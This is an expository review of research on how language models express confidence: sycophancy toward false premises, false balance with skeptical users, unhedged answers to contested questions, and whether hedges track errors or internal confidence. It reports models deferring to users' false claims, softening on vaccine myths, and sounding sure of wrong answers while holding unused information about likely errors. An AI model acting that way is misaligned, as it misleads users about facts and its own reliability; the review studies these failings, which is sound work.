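The two Qwen 3.5 models objected to false statements almost as often for the student and the professor as when someone asked whether the statements were true. They tended to stop and check the user's claim before answering. The word "wait" appeared in more than 95% of their written reasoning, compared with 17.6% for Mistral Small 4, 5.9% for Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

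The researchers tried to produce the same habit in other models by starting their replies with "Wait a minute", in English or translated, and letting them continue. They tested this on 500 student and professor requests per model and language. The models pushed back more against false statements, and in English some did so as much as when asked directly whether the statement was true. Praise and confirmation became rarer but didn't always disappear.

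Some of the extra pushback targeted true statements. The researchers acknowledge these false positives but don't report how often they occurred, so it is unclear how much better the models became at telling true premises from false ones. The methods that Wang and colleagues tested also produced false positives.

The phrase is still an easy way to get more objections from a model that rarely objects. Its effect suggests that some models can detect the error but check for it only when something in the text prompts them to.

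### False balance on settled science

Vague wording can also make a settled question look open. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in journalism, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a consensus clearly favors one of them. One of its examples is a passage saying that it is OK to conclude that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, but also OK for others to keep questioning it. False balance often comes from a sincere wish to be fair. Even-handedness suits disputes about values, but it misleads readers when one side is factually wrong.

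A sycophantic model might drift into false balance when its user doubts established science. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The three models tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are small and more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

Some of the prompts asked about an established fact, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. Others presented a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept each question the same but added one of four signals about the user's attitude: neutral, concerned about the issue, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical. The concerned version served as a control, since it would also have changed the replies if the models had reacted to strong attitudes in general.

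Cheon measured how often the replies used phrases that assert the scientific consensus, hedge, or present the matter as two-sided. As the user became more skeptical, the models responded in three different ways, but none resorted to false balance.

- Llama asserted the consensus more. The rate of such phrases rose from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly skeptical one, while hedges and two-sided phrases barely changed.
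- Qwen also asserted the consensus more, by 0.054, but Cheon reports that its tone became softer and calls this pattern "surface hedging".
- Mistral hardly changed at all. Its rate rose by 0.002.

None of the models reacted much to the concerned user. Cheon also had an independent judge compare pairs of Llama's replies to the same question. In 63.6% of pairs, the judge found the reply to the strongly skeptical user more assertive than the reply to the neutral one, so the change wasn't only a matter of counting phrases. The evidence for Qwen's softer tone is thinner, because Cheon doesn't report how much its use of hedges changed. (The paper also gives a total of 135,000 replies, although the breakdown it states multiplies to 202,500.)

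Llama's response was better than false balance, but its tone still depended on the user, even though the evidence for climate change is equally strong whether or not the user believes it. There may be good reasons to state the consensus more often to someone who doubts it, just as a teacher repeats a point that a student has missed. But the number of times Llama states the consensus then depends on the audience as well as the science.

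Cheon's most worrying result is about vaccines. The table shows how much Llama's rate of consensus phrases changed from the neutral user to the strongly skeptical one.

| Type of prompt | Climate change | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Established fact | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Myth stated by the user | +0.133 | −0.050 |

Llama's replies to climate myths became firmer when the user was skeptical, but its replies to vaccine myths became less firm. Qwen showed no such reversal on vaccines. The drop in Llama's rate of consensus phrases is small, and Cheon gives no margin of error for it. The drop also doesn't mean that the model began to endorse the myths. The result is a reason to test vaccines separately in newer models, but it doesn't prove that models in general soften on them.

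The results differed again in longer conversations. Over five turns on climate change, with the user ending in openly conspiratorial claims, Llama's average score for assertiveness fell only from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score on established facts fell by 0.38 and its score on rebutting myths rose by 0.50. Mistral's assertiveness, which had seemed unaffected by skepticism, rose by 0.17. Cheon describes the number of prompts behind these figures as modest.

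To find out why Mistral stayed steady in single replies, Cheon trained classifiers on each model's hidden states to tell neutral prompts from strongly skeptical ones. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral held its position largely because it did not detect the skepticism. If that is right, an unchanged tone is not always a sign of good judgment, because the model may have missed the user's doubt.

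### Hedging on contested questions

On a contested question, the opposite error is more likely to mislead, because a model can present one side as fact. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to search for such errors. One language model proposes a pattern in another model's behavior, writes questions to test it and checks whether it holds. In the hedging search, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for kinds of contested question that GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, answered without any hedging. Gemini's instructions gave examples such as whether seed oils cause inflammation throughout the body and what caused the collapse of Bronze Age societies.

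The researchers assumed that a well-calibrated model would hedge on at least 67% of contested questions. A pattern therefore counted only if GPT-4o mini left out hedges significantly more than 33% of the time. Gemini tested each proposed pattern in batches of 20 questions. If the true rate were 33%, 12 or more of the 20 replies in a batch would lack a hedge only about 1% of the time.

When a search tries many patterns, some will look convincing by chance, so one convincing batch is weak evidence. The method converts each batch's probability p into a score, κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores from repeated batches. With κ set at 0.5 for illustration, one batch like the one above scores about 4.6 and three in a row score about 96. The method then keeps only the highest-scoring patterns, with the cutoff set so that, on average, no more than about one in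 ten of them should be false.

The search reported an average of 11.97 patterns per run, and 11.69 of them held up when the researchers retested them on 100 new questions. Each run could use 600 questions, enough for at most 30 batches, so at least two in five of the patterns Gemini tried were confirmed. GPT-4o mini evidently had many areas in which it often answered contested questions without hedging. The figures don't show how often it did so overall, because the search was designed to find the worst areas.

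Madras and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own patterns of overconfidence. It proposed an average of 7.5 patterns per run, of which only 0.85 passed the second test.

Whether a missing hedge is a fault depends on two judgments. Gemini determined which questions counted as contested, and if one of them had a clear answer, an unhedged reply to it would have been correct. The researchers chose the 33% threshold.

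A word count can also miss doubt that a reader would see. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, for example, includes "may", "could", "likely" and "uncertain", but "Historians disagree about this" contains none of its hedges. Because the method matches whole words, it doesn't count "unlikely" either. Conversely, a single "may" makes a long reply count as hedged, even if the reply states its main claim flatly.

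*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, avoids some of these problems by using a language model to rate how much a reply hedges, from 1 (a clear, direct argument) to 5 (so much hedging that it is hard to find a position). The model can recognize "Historians disagree" as hedging without a word list. But the scale counts opposing arguments and caveats as hedging, along with statements of uncertainty. A reply that explains why people believe a myth before firmly rejecting it could therefore score higher than one that rejects it just as firmly in a single sentence.

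Models' caution may also depend more on how sensitive a topic is than on how uncertain the evidence is. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that models rarely gave balanced reasoning. The rate was between 0 and 11% for every topic, model and reasoning setting, and usually 0. On matters of opinion, models tended to pick arguments for one side and ignore the other, but on abortion and LGBT rights they clearly tended to avoid a direct yes or no. Those disputes are largely about values, so a balanced answer may well be appropriate. Still, if a model is careful about abortion but blunt about the causes of the Bronze Age collapse, it is not adjusting its tone to the evidence alone.

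Testing a model only on contested questions can't show whether it adjusts its tone. Suppose a model hedges in 80% of its replies about contested questions and 75% of its replies about settled ones. It would easily meet the standard that Madras and colleagues set, but a reader would learn almost nothing from its hedges about whether a question is contested. Their test suite is meant to cover both contested and settled topics, but the hedging results they report concern unhedged replies to contested questions. A fair comparison would put both kinds of question to the same model, in the same form, and count hedges in the same way.

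### Claims between true and false

Plausibility is a scale, and many claims are probably true or probably false rather than settled or contested. A model with good judgment would word its answers accordingly. No published study appears to count hedges and boosters in the replies of current leading models across a graded scale of plausibility. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested mixed claims but didn't measure hedging.

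The closest study concerns medicine, where experts grade claims by the strength of the evidence behind them. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested 22 open models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. A simple readout of the hidden states recovered information about a claim's grade in every model, but the models did no better than chance when they had to state the grade. Larger models and models trained to reason did not represent the grades more clearly, and often did so less clearly.

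That looks like the gap Wagner found for false presuppositions. But stating a grade is a different task from choosing a tone, so a model that can't name the right grade might still write "limited evidence suggests" about a weakly supported treatment. And being able to read the grade from a model's hidden state doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes.

Models do make large distinctions when researchers ask them for ratings. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), six models rated their confidence in religious beliefs at 2.10 to 3.38 on average, and in scientific beliefs at 5.48 to 6.07. Human participants' averages were much closer together, at 5.39 for religious beliefs and 5.93 for scientific ones. The models also lowered their ratings of scientific beliefs after an expert admitted ignorance, by 0.61 to 1.24 points when the expert called the matter "unknown"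 and by 1.01 to 1.58 when the expert called it a "mystery".

These models can express different degrees of confidence as numbers and revise those numbers when given new testimony. The ratings don't show whether the models would also choose more tentative words in an ordinary reply. Testing that would require giving current models claims at several levels of plausibility and examining the wording of their replies. The claims would have to be similar in topic and phrasing. Otherwise, a model that uses cautious wording for any claim about religion or medicine might seem to be responding to the evidence.

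## Do a model's hedges show how likely its answer is to be true?

Hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, but most wrong answers contain no hedge. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that five open models used without being asked to express uncertainty. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

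Each model answered 142 factual questions in a clear form and a vague one. For example, the clear form of one question asked which tribe Geronimo had been a chief of, and the vague form asked, "Of which tribe was this chief?" The vague form presupposes that the model can tell which chief the user means. Two raters then sorted the wording of the answers into three levels:

- **Hedged:** contains a phrase such as "I think" or "might".
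- **Qualified:** contains a word such as "likely" or "generally", or is a plain statement with no marker.
- **Assertive:** contains a word such as "definitely".

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge (73.2% were qualified and 2.1% assertive). That figure is probably a little high, because most researchers would count "likely" as a hedge. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The published percentages work out to these counts:

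| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong. The difference held after the researchers adjusted for differences between questions and between models, and it was very unlikely to be due to chance. But a reader who threw out every hedged answer would lose 72 right answers and still keep 390 wrong ones. The error rate would fall only from 44.3% to 40.2%.

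The AUROC was only 0.56 because hedges were too rare to separate most pairs of right and wrong answers, and some hedges were on right answers. The same percentages imply that if a wrong answer and a right answer are picked at random, only the wrong one has a hedge in about 22% of pairs, and only the right one does in about 8%. The two answers tie in the remaining 70%. Counting ties as half gives 0.57, and using all three levels of wording gives the published 0.56.

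The problem is clearest with vague questions. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time and otherwise guessed. Their guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for answers to the clear questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to vague questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to clear ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The models named the person or thing they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 guesses.

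These results depend on how people label the replies. The raters agreed only moderately about hedging until they reread the definitions and scored it again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and Sadi and colleagues later reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. Many such replies contain phrases like "I'm not sure which team", so counting them as wrong answers would probably have made hedging look like a better sign of error than it is.

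Larger commercial models did no better in one specialist field. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) collected 5,460 free-text answers about magnetic resonance imaging from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The three commercial models got about 60% of the questions right and Llama 37%, so there were many errors that the models could have hedged. Radau found no reliable relationship between wrong answers and words such as "maybe" or "possibly". This is weaker evidence than a study designed to test hedging would provide, because the analysis was an afterthought to a study of accuracy and another language model graded the answers.

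The text of an answer can help predict whether the answer is right, even if the hedges don't. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program trained to predict from a question and a model's answer whether the answer is correct. Its AUROC was 0.863 on the original answers and 0.864 after the researchers removed the hedges. Part of that score comes from recognizing hard questions, which most models get wrong. When the program had to rank different answers to the same question, its AUROC was 0.726, which is still much better than the result for hedges in Sadi's study.

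### How hedges compare with other signals

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, by sampling its answers repeatedly or by asking it for a percentage. Terranova and colleagues compared these three methods with hedges in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. They tested 23 versions of open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language.

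To score the hedges, they first had to turn words into numbers. They started from the confidence ranges that seven to ten native speakers had given for each of 80 phrases per language, and fitted a Beta distribution to each phrase's ranges. This is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, which together set where it is centered and how wide it is. For any candidate curve, let pᵢ be the share of its area that falls within the i-th speaker's range. The researchers chose the parameters that made the sum of log pᵢ as large as possible, so the best curve puts most of its area where the speakers' ranges are. (This favors narrow curves, since a spike inside an overlap shared by all the ranges would get a perfect score.)

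For a new phrase, a program found the most similar phrases in the collection and averaged their distributions. Its estimate of a phrase's mean confidence was off by 7.5 percentage points on average. To compute calibration error, the researchers spread each answer across several confidence ranges. If 60% of a hedge's distribution lay between 0.6 and 0.7, the answer counted as six-tenths of an answer in that range.

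The table lists the four signals from best to worst calibrated.

| Signal | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of the chosen letter, as a share of the total for A, B, C and D |
| Repeated sampling | The share of ten answers that gave the most common letter |
| Hedges | Native speakers' reading of the phrase the model attached to its answer |
| Stated percentages | The number the model gave |

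The percentages clustered at multiples of five. Models also sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in their answer, which makes little sense when a random guess among the four options would be right a quarter of the time.

English had the lowest calibration error, and its lead was statistically significant over every language except French. The models were also more accurate in English, and higher accuracy generally went with lower calibration error. But when the researchers adjusted for accuracy, language still made a difference, especially for hedges. In discrimination, English was significantly better than only four of the other six languages. The study doesn't establish the cause. Models may use hedges less appropriately in other languages, or the program that interpreted the hedges may rely too much on English ideas of which phrases are similar.

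Terranova and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Instruction tuning had opposite effects on the calibration of internal and verbal signals:

| Signal | Calibration after instruction tuning | Discrimination after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and repeated sampling | Generally worse | Generally better |
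| Hedges and stated percentages | Better | No consistent effect reported |

Discrimination depends only on ranking, so it can improve while calibration gets worse. The verbal signals may have improved partly because base models are bad at following an instruction to state their confidence in a set format.

### Why an earlier comparison favored hedges

A larger comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), had reached a different ranking. It tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On average, hedges were roughly 10% better than either token probabilities or stated percentages, in both calibration and discrimination.

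The findings conflict mostly because the studies measured "token probability" differently. Terranova and colleagues used a single token, the letter of the answer, so a high probability meant that the model was very likely to choose that option. In the 80-model comparison, each reply contained a short explanation, a letter and a percentage, and the researchers averaged over every token in the reply. Most of those tokens are ordinary words whose probability has little to do with whether the answer is right, so a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can score higher than an awkward explanation of a right one.

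Terranova and colleagues' own follow-up supports this explanation. They gave five of the models questions without the answer options and averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. Hedges now came out slightly ahead:

| Signal, without answer options | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 0.490 | 0.564 |
| Average token probability | 0.537 | 0.554 |

Neither signal predicted well whether an answer was correct. Both AUROC figures are close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found. The models got only about a quarter of these questions right.

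The method of scoring hedges also differed. In the 80-model comparison, another language model rated how certain each reply sounded with the percentage removed. That model was also given the explanation, so its rating could reflect more than hedges. It tended to give low ratings to replies that ignored the instructions, and many of those replies were wrong, which made the smallest models look surprisingly good. The AUROC for hedges was 0.763 for Qwen3-0.6B, which answered 25% of the questions correctly, but 0.705 for Qwen3-32B, which answered 70% correctly. The researchers attribute the small models' high scores to failures to follow instructions rather than good judgment. They also dropped an average of 17% of replies because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score.

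Even in that study, GPT-4.1's hedges were less well calibrated than its token probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.166 compared with 0.074. The hedges were still better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The two studies agree about repeated sampling. Tao and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it takes a lot of computation, but tested it separately on Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-32B, repeated sampling did better than hedges, with a calibration error of 0.082 compared with 0.218 and an AUROC of 0.817 compared with 0.705.

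Tao and colleagues appear to disagree with Terranova and colleagues about instruction tuning, but their data are closer than their conclusions. Tao and colleagues wrote that further training improved all three of their signals. In their full results, however, the calibration error of token probabilities rose in all six pairs of Qwen3 models that they tested with and without instruction tuning. For the 14-billion-parameter pair, it rose from 0.270 to 0.292 while the error of the stated percentages fell from 0.335 to 0.266, which is the same pattern that Terranova and colleagues found.

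### Hedging on request

Both comparisons told the models to express their uncertainty, which ordinary users rarely do. A later study by some of the same researchers shows how much this matters. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, gave models short, difficult factual questions from a set called SimpleQA, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They scored the wording with a small program trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences. These are some of the AUROC figures for separating right answers from wrong ones:

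| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With the plain prompt, the wording of most models was almost useless as a warning of errors, much as in Sadi's study. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal and GPT-5 hardly at all. So some models have usable information about their likely errors that they leave out of ordinary answers.

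These figures aren't directly comparable with Sadi's 0.56, because a refusal to answer counts as zero confidence here, whereas Sadi and colleagues excluded refusals. A model gets credit for declining a question it would have got wrong, which may partly explain GPT-5 mini's high score with the plain prompt. That score fell to 0.54 and 0.57 on two other sets of questions.

The calibration figures, which do exclude refusals, also improved. Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But a model that gets most questions wrong can reduce its calibration error just by hedging everything more. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model added hedges to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

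### Choosing words for a known probability

If a model's hedges don't track its errors, the model may have a poor estimate of its chance of being right, or it may have a good estimate but express it badly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the second possibility by giving models the probabilities, so the models needed no knowledge of the subject.

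Each prompt described a forecast of an event, such as a flood, cancer or a sighting of the northern lights, and listed 100 estimates of the event's probability. The researchers drew the estimates from Beta distributions with peaks from 0.05 to 0.95, and varied a second parameter, k, that controlled how tightly the estimates clustered around the peak. Nine models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood of the event, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

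The researchers' measure of calibration is closer to a measure of discrimination. For each pair of forecasts that a model described with different phrases, they checked whether the stronger phrase went with the higher number, counting ties as half. With only two phrases, this is the AUROC. They then multiplied the result by log(number of phrases used) ÷ log(7), to penalize models that used few of the phrases. With perfect ordering, a model that used all seven phrases would score 1, and one that used only two would score 0.36.

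| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 was very good at describing likelihood. It used the same phrase every time it was given the same forecast, and its wording hardly changed between subjects such as cancer and restaurants. Its phrases fit the probabilities that experts attach to them, with an average error of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate how likely the event was.

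Cerda-Mardini and colleagues then gave the models the peak and k directly, in case the long list of estimates had confused them. No model's scores improved, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the numbers.

The low uncertainty scores are harder to interpret, for three reasons:

- **The question was ambiguous.** Some prompts asked how uncertain "the event" was. If every estimate of a flood's probability is close to 50%, the forecast is precise but the flood itself is as uncertain as it could be. A model could reasonably choose "highly certain" or "highly uncertain".
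- **k doesn't fully determine the spread.** With k at 50, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.07 when the peak is 0.45, but only about 0.035 when it is 0.05. When the researchers scored the models against the actual spread, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.
- **All the forecasts were fairly precise.** A standard deviation of 0.07 was about the largest in the test, so none of the forecasts clearly called for "completely uncertain". The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", and the scoring penalized them for leaving out the extreme ones.

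The likelihood results are clearer. GPT-5.4 chose suitable words for almost any probability it was given, but Radau found that it was also one of the models whose hedges didn't indicate which answers on magnetic resonance imaging were wrong. A lack of suitable vocabulary can't explain that failure. Either GPT-5.4 had no good estimate of its own chance of being right, or it had one and didn't use it when it wrote the answer.

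## Do a model's words match its internal confidence, and should they?

A model's words match its internal confidence only loosely, even when it is told to hedge. This problem is separate from whether its hedges warn of errors, because a model that sounds sure of a wrong answer may be sure of it. To study the match, researchers need an estimate of confidence that doesn't come from the answer's wording.

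### Asking the same question again

The usual method is to repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. Models choose their words partly at random, so an unsure model tends to give different answers on different runs. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, illustrated the method with the question of when Barack Obama was born. Suppose a model answers "1961". The estimate takes three steps:

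1. Ask the question K more times, without showing the model its earlier answers.
2. Count the new answers that contradict "1961". "August 4, 1961" doesn't contradict it, but "1962" and "Probably 1955" do.
3. Divide that count by K and subtract the result from 1.

If 3 of 10 new answers contradict the model's first answer, "1961", its intrinsic confidence in that answer is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Researchers often sample 20 new answers.

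The method counts contradictions because two different answers can both be right. If a model is asked where Obama was born and answers "Honolulu" on one run and "Hawaii" on the next, the answers don't contradict each other.

Evasive answers are harder to count. Yona and colleagues (2024) treat them as agreeing with the original claim, while Liu and Cohan count an irrelevant reply as half a contradiction. If 2 of 20 new replies contradict a claim and 4 avoid the subject, the first rule gives a confidence of 0.9 and the second gives 0.8.

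Whichever rule they use, researchers are measuring how stable an answer is. An answer can be stable because the model has good evidence for it or because its training text repeated the same mistake many times.

The method has another weakness when a question contains a false premise. A model asked ten times why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which it isn't, might offer an explanation every time. None of the replies would contradict the premise, so the model would seem certain of it. Yet the same model might say no if asked whether the wall is visible from there. To estimate confidence in a premise, researchers would have to ask about it directly. Yona and colleagues repeated the original question instead, as did Liu and Cohan.

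### Scoring the match

Faithfulness compares intrinsic confidence with linguistic confidence. Yona and colleagues define linguistic confidence as the probability a reader would assign to a claim from the reply alone. In practice, another language model estimates this probability. Its estimates are close to people's own for common hedges. In Liu and Cohan's check, the estimates for sentences with "likely" averaged 0.71, and the median human reading of "likely" is 0.70.

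A reply's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between intrinsic and linguistic confidence across all its claims. If a model's intrinsic confidence in "1961" is 0.7, three possible replies would score as follows, using illustrative figures for linguistic confidence.

| Reply | Linguistic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| He was born in 1961. | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| He was likely born in 1961. | 0.7 | 1.0 |
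| I'm really not sure, but it may have been 1961. | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The score penalizes too much hedging as well as too little. It takes no account of whether Obama was in fact born in 1961.

With a simple average over many replies, a model whose intrinsic confidence is nearly always high could score well by always sounding certain. The main score, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), corrects for this by sorting answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, averaging faithfulness within each band, and weighting every band equally. A model that always sounds certain has a faithfulness of 0.9 when its intrinsic confidence is 0.9, but only 0.1 when its confidence is 0.1. Averaged over the whole range, it scores 0.5.

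In 2024, Yona and colleagues found that five GPT and Gemini models did little better than that. With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on one set, but no other model passed 0.63, even with examples to follow. In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues put the typical range for leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

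They describe 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but one that gives every answer the same moderate hedge does much better:

| Linguistic confidence of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

The last model scores higher than Gemini Ultra, although its hedges are unrelated to how confident it is in each answer. The gap between its wording and its confidence is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25. A cMFG of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model adjusts its wording to its confidence. The correlation between the two is better evidence, and it was weak in the best results from 2024.

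Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, also found a weak correlation, using a different method. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each judgment and score its own uncertainty. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how assertive each explanation sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both rank the explanations in the same order.

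In a survey of 467 Americans, the correlation between the model's certainty and how assertive people found the explanations was only 0.15. But the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite explanations for the survey to sound more or less assertive, which would have weakened the correlation whatever the model's own habits were, so 0.3 is the fairer figure. They also measured certainty by the model's own report rather than by the stability of its answers, so a low correlation could mean that the reported scores were poor measures of its certainty.

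### Letting each model use hedges in its own way

A model could fail all these tests and still hedge meaningfully. It might say "perhaps" whenever it is quite sure and "probably" whenever it has real doubts. A new user would misread it, but someone who learned its habits could tell how confident it was. Liu and Cohan tested whether models have such habits.

They defined the marker internal confidence of a hedge as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it:

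MIC = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_S) ÷ S

Here S is the number of sentences with that hedge in the model's answers to one set of questions, and c₁ to c_S are the model's confidence in each of those sentences. If "likely" appears in three sentences with confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its marker internal confidence is the average, 0.7.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama families on 11 datasets, which covered topics such as obscure facts, school science and common sense. They prompted the models to hedge precisely, with at most one epistemic marker per sentence. They excluded markers that a model rarely used, and counted the absence of a hedge as a marker.

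They first checked how well a model's average confidence when using a hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 when they came from a different one. The error was larger across datasets for every model, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who had learned what GPT-5 means by "likely" in one subject would often be wrong about what it means in another.

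The averages for Qwen3-32B show how far the meanings shift:

| Hedge | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Spotting invented answers (HaluEval) | School science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Qwen3-32B's internal confidence depends more on the subject than on the hedge it uses. Its confidence is much higher when it writes "possibly" about school science than when it writes "probably" about an obscure fact. Across the 13 models, the internal confidence behind a given hedge tended to be higher on datasets where the model got more answers right, with a correlation above 0.6 for seven of them.

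People's hedges shift in meaning too. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. So a shift between subjects isn't a fault in itself, and readers can allow for it if they know how hard the question is for the model. But people who ask about an unfamiliar subject are unlikely to know that.

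The hedges also differed little from one another within a dataset, even though the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan measured the variation in hedges with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Each model's average was between 0.08 and 0.29. If the mean confidence is 0.8, a coefficient of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06.

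This narrow range also makes the prediction errors misleadingly small. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model, at 0.08 within datasets and 0.12 across them, but its hedges were also among the least distinct. If a model is about equally confident whichever hedge it uses, its confidence is easy to predict from any hedge, but readers learn little from which one it chose.

### Whether to hedge, and which hedge to choose

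Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across datasets, which was at first the most encouraging result. Liu and Cohan measured this similarity with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They then recalculated it without the sentences that had no hedge.

| Model | All markers | Hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
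| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |

The correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models, all except Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the apparent consistency had come from whether the models hedged, rather than which hedge they chose. For most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge, but little from whether that hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

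Some of the fall may be due to chance. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-32B's averages for "probably" and "likely" differ by only 0.01, so a few different sentences could reverse their order. This hardly excuses the models, because a reader can learn little from which hedge a model chose when the averages are so close. A more important limit is that the models answered in one to three short sentences, with their reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

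### Models that reason before they answer

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. It tested seven models, with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on difficult questions in mathematics, science, law and other fields.

To estimate a model's confidence in a reasoning step, Gani and colleagues kept the reasoning up to that step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They did this for up to 20 steps of each reasoning text. Repeating the whole question doesn't work well here because each run may take different steps, and there is no simple way to match them. They also estimated confidence in two other ways, one using token probabilities alone and the other combining them with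 the model's hidden states and carrying uncertainty forward from earlier steps.

The three estimates disagreed about the same texts. They didn't even agree on which of two models was more confident:

| Average over five datasets | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic confidence | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic confidence: resampled steps | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Intrinsic confidence: token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.69 |
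| Intrinsic confidence: hidden states and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounds more confident than QwQ-32B. It is also more confident as measured by token probabilities, but less confident by the other two estimates.

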